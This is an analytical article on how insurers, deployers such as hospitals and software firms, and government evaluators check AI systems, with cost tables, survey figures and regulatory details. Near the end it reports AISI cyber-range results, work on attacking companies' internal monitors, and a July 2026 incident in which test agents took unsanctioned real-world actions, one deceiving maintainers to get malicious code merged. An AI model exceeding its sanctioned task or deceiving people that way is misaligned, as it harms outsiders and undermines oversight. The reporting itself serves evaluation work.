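Proeve says most AI underwriting consists of questions about governance, such as who approves a new system and whether a person oversees it. Beazley's underwriters ask such questions as a condition of cover, according to CSIS. A deployer could give truthful and satisfactory answers while its agent holds credentials that let it delete every backup. Cyber insurers learned the limits of questionnaires in the same way.

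Outside scans helped cyber insurers check some of those answers, but they reveal less about AI. An insurer can probe a client's public chatbot, but that won't show what permissions an internal agent has or how large a payment it can approve. To find that out, the insurer needs the client's cooperation, and clients fear that the insurer will use what it learns to refuse a claim.

Insurers also have a reason not to look for weaknesses in their clients' systems. Proeve learned at a cyber insurance business that an insurer that finds a weakness in a client's network and does nothing about it can be sued for negligence. He thinks the problem is worse for AI, where weaknesses are harder to define and there may be no patch. He would like a separate rating body between insurer and client. The history of bond ratings suggests that much would then depend on who paid the rating body.

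### What a premium can pay for

An insurer has to fund its testing from the premium. If a year's premium is between 0.3% and 3% of the limit, a policy with a $50m limit would bring in $150,000 to $1.5m. That money would also have to cover claims, brokers' commissions, staff and profit.

Running Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a collection of standard benchmarks, on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, according to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re cited in Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). An insurer could easily afford that for a $50m policy, but the benchmarks measure what the model can do and wouldn't show how a client's agent might fail.

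A closer investigation costs far more. Apollo Research's pilot inside OpenAI took six people four months, or two person-years. At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, a similar review would cost $500,000 before computing costs.

| Policy limit | Yearly premium at 0.3% to 3% | $5,000 benchmark run as a share of premium | $500,000 review as a share of premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | $3,000 to $30,000 | 17% to 167% | 17 to 167 times the premium |
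| $50m | $150,000 to $1.5m | 0.3% to 3% | 33% to 333% |
| $100m | $300,000 to $3m | 0.2% to 2% | 17% to 167% |

The first row shows why a questionnaire makes sense for a small client. $5,000 of testing could use up the whole premium, while asking about backups costs the insurer almost nothing.

The $100m row marks the level above which insurers look much more closely, according to Trout. Munich Re's maximum is $50m. Under these assumptions, even at $100m an in-depth review would cost at least a sixth of the premium and might cost more than all of it.

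Testing can't save an insurer more than the claims it would otherwise pay, and insurers normally set the premium above the claims they expect. The premium is therefore a rough ceiling on what testing one client is worth to the insurer. A test can be worth more if it shows that the client is much riskier than the insurer thought, because the insurer can then raise the premium or refuse to renew.

Testing takes a smaller share of premiums if the insurer tests a model once and uses the results for every client that runs it. With 100 clients insured for up to $50m each, it would collect $15m to $150m a year in premiums, and the $500,000 review would cost 0.3% to 3% of that. But the insurer would be covering up to $5bn in losses for clients who all depend on the same model. If one fault led a tenth of them to claim their full limit, it would owe $500m, or between three and 33 years of premiums.

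### When one fault causes thousands of claims

Insurance is easiest to sell when accidents happen independently. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a $1m claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100, costing $100m, and will rarely see more than 130. If the claims all come from one fault in a shared model, and that fault has a 1% chance of appearing each year, the average yearly cost is still $100m, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10bn in a bad one.

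Insurers name this correlated loss as a main reason for their caution. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the industry could handle a single $400m loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Munich Re points to an outage at a large technology provider in November 2025. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the outage cost an estimated $5bn to $15bn. It shows how much can depend on one supplier, but not how often AI models will fail in the same way.

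Some AI errors are much more correlated across firms than others. If one firm stores its backups next to its live data, other firms may not have made the same mistake, so an insurer can cover thousands of firms against such mistakes and expect a fairly steady number of claims. But a dangerous tendency in a model they all use could harm all of them at once.

Insurers should therefore be most willing to cover errors in clients' own set-ups. They could help more with flaws in the shared model, because pooling clients' losses would reduce free-riding, but those pooled losses also lead insurers to limit or withdraw cover. Some in the industry want the government to bear the largest losses.

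### Models that insurers can't test

Gallagher Re's June 2026 report, *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, identified restricted access to models as another obstacle. Anthropic had released its Mythos model only to vetted partners, because the model was good at finding software weaknesses and writing code to exploit them. Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, argued that insurers can't meaningfully price a model that nobody independent can evaluate. They would then charge extra for uncertainty or cover less.

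An insurer whose clients use ordinary released models doesn't need access to Mythos, a restricted model, to test their agents. But if someone used Mythos or a similar model to attack company networks, cyber insurers would pay many of the claims, including those from firms that had never used the model. According to data cited by Gallagher Re, the average time between the disclosure of a software weakness and its exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026.

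The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos, which most insurers could not examine, and found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 did about as well on the same cyber tests. If the institute shared enough detail, insurers could use its findings to set prices, although tests of what a model can do don't measure how many clients will suffer an attack or what it will cost.

Gallagher Re's criticism of benchmarks applies to every model, restricted or not. Scores on some well-known tests are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate good models from better ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scores about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions. Developers also train models on material from the tests, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. And benchmarks don't show whether many clients' systems would fail at the same time.

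Pocock warns that without better tests, insurers may treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety. That would steer clients towards the same few models and make correlated losses worse. Gallagher Re earns money from arranging reinsurance, so it would benefit from a larger market for AI cover, but its technical criticism may still be right.

Insurers have long used nine criteria to decide whether a risk is insurable. According to CSIS, generative AI fails three of them: the largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will occur, and the client knows much more than the insurer.

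### What the largest developers can and can't insure

When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in 2026, it told investors that its insurance might not be enough for claims over misuse of its models, the models' own behaviour or their use in high-risk settings. It also said that it might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. It warned that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the filing at length.

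A company selling shares has good reason to disclose every risk it can think of, since investors can sue over what it leaves out. The risk section of Anthropic's filing takes up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warnings therefore don't prove that insurers have turned Anthropic down, though they are consistent with what insurers say. George Lewin-Smith, who runs Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. He sells AI insurance, so he gains from talk of a shortage.

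OpenAI had obtained only about $300m of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to unnamed sources in a Financial Times story summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. It was considering whether to set aside investors' money for lawsuits. Anthropic was already using its own money to help pay a $1.5bn copyright settlement, five times OpenAI's reported cover.

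These developers therefore mostly insure themselves against large claims. They still have a reason to avoid losses they can afford, so insurance doesn't make them careless. But no insurer has billions of dollars at risk, which would give it a reason to send engineers to inspect the systems. If several insurers share the $300m, each has even less at stake and would like the others to pay for the inspection.

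Directors' and officers' insurance might give insurers more influence than one would expect from these sums. It protects managers' own money when someone sues them over how they ran the company. The investor David Sacks, who is on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer might in some cases refuse this cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. Executives would then have a personal reason to fix such problems, but also a reason to discourage staff from reporting them in writing.

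### What a small policy tells a customer

Supporters of AI insurance reply that even a policy far smaller than the possible loss shows that somebody outside the company examined the system and was willing to risk money on it. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that small AI firms need insurance to win contracts with large customers, and need the insurer's safeguards to get the insurance. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, and Trout works for it, so they are also describing their company's business plan.

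The argument is reasonable when the insurer tests the system and turns some applicants away. A hospital choosing between two suppliers learns something if only one could pass the test. But if the insurer set the price from revenue and headcount, a careless supplier could have bought the same policy, so the hospital learns very little from it.

The price of a policy can also indicate how risky the insurer thinks the system is. If an insurer charges $1.5m for a $50m policy, it breaks even, ignoring expenses, when the yearly chance of a full claim is 3%. If it charges $150,000, it breaks even at 0.3%. The cheaper policy is much better evidence that the insurer trusts the system, provided the insurer investigated it. A customer who sees only a certificate of insurance can't tell the two policies apart.

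The policy limit also determines which errors the insurer has reason to care about. With a $50m limit, it loses the same amount whether the client's system causes $50m of harm or $50bn. It would pay for a safeguard that makes $50m accidents less common, but would gain nothing from one that keeps a $50m accident from becoming a $50bn disaster. Its willingness to sell the policy is therefore poor evidence that anyone has looked for the second kind of safeguard.

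## What deployers check before and after they adopt a system

When an insurer excludes AI losses or caps its payout, the deployer bears much of the cost and so has a reason to check the system. Deployers also usually encounter failures first, and they know what a correct answer looks like in their own work. A hospital, for example, eventually learns which of its patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Deployers can also stop using a product that fails. Surveys and workplace records show how far they use these advantages, and hospitals have the best data.

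### How many hospitals test their models

US hospitals use predictive models to estimate which patients will deteriorate, miss an appointment or return soon after discharge. Most of these models calculate a risk score from patient records and can't write text or take actions, so they aren't frontier AI systems. But a hospital that buys one has to decide, like any other deployer, whether to trust the seller's figures or test the model on its own cases.

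A 2025 *Health Affairs* paper by Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues found that 65% of hospitals used such models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own patients' data, but only 44% had tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: Hospitals Need to Improve Accuracy, Bias Measurement in AI*. A biased model works less well for some groups of patients than for others.

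Later figures from ONC, the US health department's office for health technology, separate hospitals that test most of their models from those that test only a few.

| Check | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least some models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% | 79% |

Nong's figures are close to those in the first column and probably measure much the same thing, so the 82% and 74% in the last column don't show an increase from 61% and 44%. The share of hospitals that test most of what they use rose between the two years, but the share that test anything at all barely changed.

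These figures probably overstate how much testing hospitals do. About half of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and those that test more may have been more likely to reply. ONC weighted the answers for size, ownership and similar traits, but that can't correct for differences in how diligent hospitals are. The survey also didn't ask how thorough a test was, so a one-off comparison on a few hundred patients could count the same as a year-long trial. The person who knew most about health technology at each hospital was supposed to answer, yet 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital tested for accuracy and 21% didn't know whether it tested for bias.

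Hospitals that build their own models are more likely to test them locally, according to MedTech Dive's account of Nong's study. This is possibly because they employ people who know how to run the tests. Most hospitals use models from the company that supplies their electronic health records, and some may assume that the supplier has tested them.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a hospital testing a supplier's claims involves Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of electronic health records. Epic sold a model that warned staff when a patient was likely to develop sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

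Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) gives the model's claimed AUC as 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan checked Epic's sepsis prediction model against the records of nearly 30,000 of the university's own patients. The model ranked patients correctly only 63% of the time, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, rarely caught one that staff had overlooked and often raised false alarms.

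Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic built the model. Epic identified sepsis cases partly from billing codes, which departments and hospitals use differently. It also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way can score well by picking up signs that a doctor is already worried, but an alert that arrives after the doctor has acted isn't much use. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that a later Michigan study raised the same possibility.

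Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, 17 months after the Michigan paper. *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, a STAT report based on company documents, says that Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before use and that the new version relied less on antibiotic orders. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. The company told Becker's that this definition hadn't existed when it built the first version, so it didn't present the change as a response to the Michigan paper.

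The updated sepsis model seems better than the earlier version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays at four large health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The studies of the two versions used different patients, so the difference between their scores isn't a reliable measure of the improvement. Results varied a lot between institutions, and staff still got many false alarms.

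This history supports much of the case for deployers. Michigan had the outcomes, could show without access to Epic's code that the claimed figure didn't hold there, and published a result that other hospitals could use. Some hospitals also used their power to stop the alerts. The first version sent so many that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off, according to another STAT report, *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*.

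But hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before Michigan published. A hospital that switches off a bad alarm protects its own staff but doesn't warn anyone else. Michigan, however, had academics who advance their careers by publishing. A smaller hospital would have faced the same free-rider problem, paying for a study that mostly benefited others.

Free-riding on other deployers' tests also works less well when a system's flaws differ from site to site. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals prompted by how much the model's performance varied between hospitals. A good result in Michigan is therefore limited evidence that the model will work at a hospital in Oregon, so each hospital has some reason to run its own test.

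### Hospitals and generative AI

Hospitals adopted generative AI much faster than they had adopted predictive models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Part of that rise comes from a broader survey question in 2025, because the 2024 figure counted only generative AI built into the health record. On that narrower measure, use still rose from 32% to 61%.

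The most common tool, used by 73% of hospitals, is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. About a third use AI to write discharge summaries, and about a third offer patients a chatbot. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% got at least some of it from suppliers other than their health-record company. Richwine and colleagues measured adoption but not testing, so the best national figures don't show how many of these hospitals checked the drafts before relying on them.

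*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) provides indirect evidence from the year before. It compares hospitals' use of generative AI with how carefully they checked their predictive models, measured by how many of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) each hospital ran on most of those models.

| Checks run on most predictive models | Already using generative AI in 2024 | Planning to within a year |
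|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% |
| One | 61% | 18% |
| Two | 55% | 21% |
| All three | 40% | 40% |

Hospitals that ran all three checks were less likely than those that ran one or two to be using generative AI already, and more likely to be planning to use it. This might mean that careful hospitals wait. But for-profit hospitals were also unusually likely to be planning to use it, and many belong to large chains that decide for all their sites, so decisions by a few chains could explain some of the pattern. More worryingly, more than a quarter of the hospitals that ran none of the checks on most of their predictive models had already adopted generative AI.

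Checking generative AI is also harder. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with whether the patient developed sepsis, but a drafted note has no such outcome, so somebody who was in the room has to read it and remember what the patient said. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and found that the output could be good on average and still contain serious errors and need a lot of checking. Clinicians may spend the time they save on writing reading the drafts instead, and those in a hurry can skip the reading.

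Some hospitals routinely check the AI systems they use. Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), interviewed several deployers for *The Missing Layer*. IVOs are private bodies that would test AI systems against outcomes the government sets. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, said it uses one language model to grade another's output, requires a person to sign off, and measures error rates. He acknowledged that the hospital still can't predict which outputs will be wrong. Human reviewers also come to trust the system too readily, or tire of its alerts.

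Gusto, which runs payroll and HR software for small businesses, has experts check the compliance guidance that its customer-facing tools draw on. This is sensible because Gusto checks a limited body of guidance once instead of checking every answer, but it misses errors where a tool misreads correct guidance.

Fathom chose whom to interview and quote, and it describes these deployers as among the most sophisticated. Their practices are therefore evidence of what a well-funded organisation can do, but not of what is normal. Fathom also gains from the conclusion that even these deployers need outside help. Nadkarni's view was more qualified. He thought that external auditors made sense for high-risk decisions but that having them for every use would be unworkable.

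### When AI writes most of the code

Software firms keep much better records of checking than hospitals do. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, a colleague normally reviews it, and the system logs who approved it and what they wrote. If the change turns out to be bad, somebody can undo it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company did not limit spending on the tools. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

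| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21 | 44 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The company hit its target in the tenth month, but AI doesn't account for the whole increase. Using their more cautious method, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a typical developer's output by about 50%.

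Reviewers couldn't keep up with the company's pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

Reviewers gave AI-written code at least as much attention as other code submitted in the same month. They were just as likely to look at it, wrote about 9% more comments on it, and took about 20% longer to approve it. Review declined for all code because reviewers had a fixed amount of time and the queue kept growing.

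The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, though one might expect more reverts if weaker review had let more faults through. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which seems fair. It doesn't show that checking held up, partly because the number of bad changes can grow even when the revert rate doesn't. If a firm merges 1,000 changes and reverts 20, then later merges 3,000 and reverts 60, the rate is still 2%, but three times as many bad changes have reached customers. At the company studied, the model estimates that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 and all pull requests by a factor of 1.8.

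Developers revert a change only if somebody notices a fault. If fewer people read the code, they may find fewer of its mistakes, which lowers the revert rate without making the code better. Developers can also fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and pull requests that fixed bugs rose 2.6 times per developer, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether those fixes dealt with old bugs or with new ones that AI had introduced. In the week or two after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. That is mildly reassuring, but a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

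The company is a single, unusually enthusiastic case. Evidence from open code repositories is broader but less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People other than the contributor reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted. Among "fleet operators", the study's term for a heavily automated group, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% counting only repositories that stayed active throughout.

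*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests co-written by a person and an AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Contributors with little stake in the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Both findings can be true if reviewers look harder at the AI code they do review and skip the rest.

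Deployers should be well placed to check AI systems that write software. Their staff are experts, automated tests take little effort, and bad code harms the firm's own product. If checking declines even there, firms that use AI for work they understand less well probably don't do better.

### What weakens a deployer's reason to check

A deployer has less at stake when customers or strangers bear the harm. The hospital figures are consistent with this, since fewer hospitals test for bias than for accuracy. An inaccurate model wastes the time of the hospital's own staff, while a biased one mostly hurts patients, who may never find out. Another explanation, unrelated to incentives, is that a small hospital may not have enough patients in each group to measure bias.

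Deployers can also face a principal-agent problem, because the company bears the loss from a bad system, perhaps years later, while the manager who introduced it gets the credit now. The software company's target counted merged pull requests, so a team that spent a week reading code carefully would have looked less productive than one that approved it unread. Other firms apply more direct pressure. He et al. cite reports that Shopify set effective use of AI as "a fundamental expectation" of every employee and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. Under such pressure, an employee who reports that a tool is unreliable may seem unable to use it.

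A deployer's test results apply only to the version tested, and a developer can replace that version without renaming the product. A firm that isn't told about the change won't know that its results no longer apply. Frequent updates also make testing more expensive. If each round of testing costs $50,000, a firm that tests every version spends $50,000 a year when versions last a year, and $200,000 a year when they last three months. A firm can keep the cost down by saving a few hundred past cases with known answers and rerunning them at intervals.

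A model's performance can decline as the conditions it is used in change, even if nobody alters the model. Mayo Clinic Platform mentions a STAT analysis in which the Epic model's predictive value fell significantly over time. A single test before purchase would have missed this decline.

Suppliers of business software commonly cap their liability to a customer, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, a hypothetical clinic that pays $60,000 a year for an AI note-taker and loses $2m because of an error in it could recover at most 3% of its loss from the supplier. This gives the clinic more reason to check the product, because it bears nearly all of the loss. But the supplier, which can repair the product, has little money at stake beyond the clinic's future business.

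Dave Garland, whose firm invests for the US estate agents' association, complained to Fathom that industries like his bear all the liability for systems they neither control nor fully audit. He is a buyer arguing for better terms, and Fathom quotes no contract to support his claim. Fathom concedes that model developers mostly can't see what their customers use a model for, which is a fair reason for a developer to refuse unlimited liability. A developer that charges a few cents for an answer also can't easily insure what a surgeon or a lender does with it.

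Copyright is the main exception. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to defend business customers against claims that a model's output had copied protected work. These promises shift the loss to the party that chose the training data and give customers less reason to check for copied passages. Microsoft reduced some of that moral hazard by requiring customers to use the content filters built into its products. Developers could make similar promises about deleted databases or wrong doses, but those errors depend much more on how the customer has set up the system, which may be why the promises have centred on copyright.

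### Rules for banks and for deployers in Europe

US banks have had formal guidance on checking models since 2011. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30bn in assets.

Under bank regulators' guidance on models, a bank should normally validate a model before first using it, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it as products and markets change. The bank should also arrange for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and senior enough to get the model changed. Seniority matters because a manager who wants a quick launch could otherwise ignore the criticism. When a bank buys a model, the regulators acknowledge that the seller may withhold its code, data or methods, but they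 still expect the bank to find out how the model works and whether it stays accurate.

This guidance doesn't cover frontier AI systems. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to decide on suitable controls under their general risk management. An AI agent that answers borrowers' complaints is therefore excluded, even though the same bank's credit-scoring formula is covered. The guidance also isn't enforceable for the models it does cover. Regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

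The OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that regulators would soon ask banks for information about their use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act puts binding duties on deployers, but only for uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. These deployers must follow the supplier's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and, where they control the input data, make sure it suits the system's purpose. They must report serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities. If they think the system presents a risk, they must tell both and suspend its use.

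That list mostly covers monitoring a system in use. The supplier has the main duty to test the system before sale, although a deployer that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can take on the supplier's duties too. A coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database would normally fall outside the high-risk list.

The duties also don't apply yet, because the EU postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the rules will apply to listed uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

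### Errors that deployers won't look for

Deployers are best placed to find errors that a system makes often in their own work. A bank that uses a model to summarise complaints can compare 200 summaries with the originals in a few days, without anyone's permission. If one summary in 20 leaves out something important, the bank should find about ten. It can then change its instructions to the model, add a human check or buy something else.

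Rare errors are harder to detect, because one deployer may not see enough cases to notice a pattern. A firm that runs 1,000 agent sessions a month would see a one-in-10,000 fault about once every ten months, and might blame bad luck or a careless employee. A hundred such firms would see about ten cases a month, but somebody has to collect their reports before the fault looks like a property of the model. A firm embarrassed that it gave the agent too much access may not send one.

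The bank has no business reason, however, to check for dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model that summarises its complaints could also help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company. An attacker would use that capability through another account, against other people, and the bank would lose no more than anyone else. Its share of the harm in the earlier economic model is therefore close to zero.

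Checking whether a model can give dangerous laboratory instructions would be expensive for a bank, which employs nobody who can judge whether the instructions would work. The bank can query the model, but when the model refuses, the bank can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or a filter has blocked the answer. The strongest response a deployer has is to cancel the contract, which would leave the capability available to everyone else.

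## What government evaluators can see, find and compel

Government evaluators look for problems that a bank has no business reason to find. For example, they test whether a model can break into computer networks, to protect people who may never use the model. The main evaluators are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. AISI regularly publishes test results but can't order a developer to do anything. The AI Office can, but its powers date only from August 2026.

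### Law, money and staff

Neither AISI nor CAISI has regulatory powers of its own. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the US government nor developers have to act on CAISI's findings. CAISI also lacks permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, so a hostile administration could abolish it without a vote in Congress.

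CAISI has about $15m to spend in 2026, a third of it from a loan. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before its powers took effect.

| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over developers | None directly | None | Can demand information and access, restrict sales and impose fines |
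| How it gets models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | By law, since 2 August 2026 |
| Funding | Almost six times CAISI's | About $15m in 2026 | Within the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Small | 36 in the evaluation unit |
| Publication | Frequent, including on its own mistakes | Assessment reports stopped in June 2026 | Announced its first information requests without naming the recipients |

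### Access that developers grant

In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated older agreements, so the five biggest US developers now all let the government test models before release. CAISI said developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and that testing can happen in classified settings. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models.

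AISI gets similar access. It can switch off a model's cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with cyberattacks, so unlike a bank with an ordinary account, it can tell whether a model lacks a skill or a filter is hiding it. AISI also lists a July 2026 post about attacking frontier AI companies' internal monitors to find weaknesses. Such attacks require more than query access.

The developer decides which version the evaluator sees and for how long. It could refuse access without breaking any law in Britain or the United States.

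The White House has tried to make US testing more regular by issuing an order in which it asks companies to share previews of powerful models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework for testing these models is voluntary and covers hacking capabilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). When the White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, it did not disclose the document, the test metrics or a start date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It still had not published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

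It is reasonable to keep some tests secret, since a developer who knows the questions can train for them. But outsiders who can't see the framework can't tell whether a model can fail, or what happens if it does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on faith in institutions.

The US government can compel developers, but not through CAISI. In 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline. According to Transformer, those tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

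### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's best-known tests use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

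A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six completions could easily be luck, though the first completions of Cooling Tower suggest a real improvement.

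These networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders, the model started with network access, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it couldn't tell how the model would do against a well-defended one.

A result like this gives the developer no obvious fault to repair, because a model that can break into a network can also find weaknesses for the network's owner to fix. The practical response is to control who gets the model. Anthropic restricted Mythos to vetted partners, but AISI doesn't claim to have caused that decision. The next version Anthropic supplied was better at attacking networks.

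AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

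Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one Windows protection, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. An error in the range's router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so the test was easier than AISI had intended.

Running a test like this is cheap compared with designing it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so 12 runs would cost about $2,000. Testing for rare faults costs far more. The 30,000 sessions needed to catch the one-in-10,000 deletion fault would cost $5m at $168 each, a third of CAISI's budget for the year.

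The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was the first to publish a response to the Zero Energy results. It told organisations to reassess their defences and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A government evaluator can thus reduce the harm from a dangerous model by warning its likely victims, even if the developer changes nothing. An insurer could also warn its own clients, but it has little reason to warn anyone else.

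### The July incident

In late July 2026, agents in one of AISI's own tests acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge, with seven models on two cyber ranges. Agents went beyond the exercise in this way in 10 of the runs, and AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
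|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code approved for a public software project by deceiving people. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

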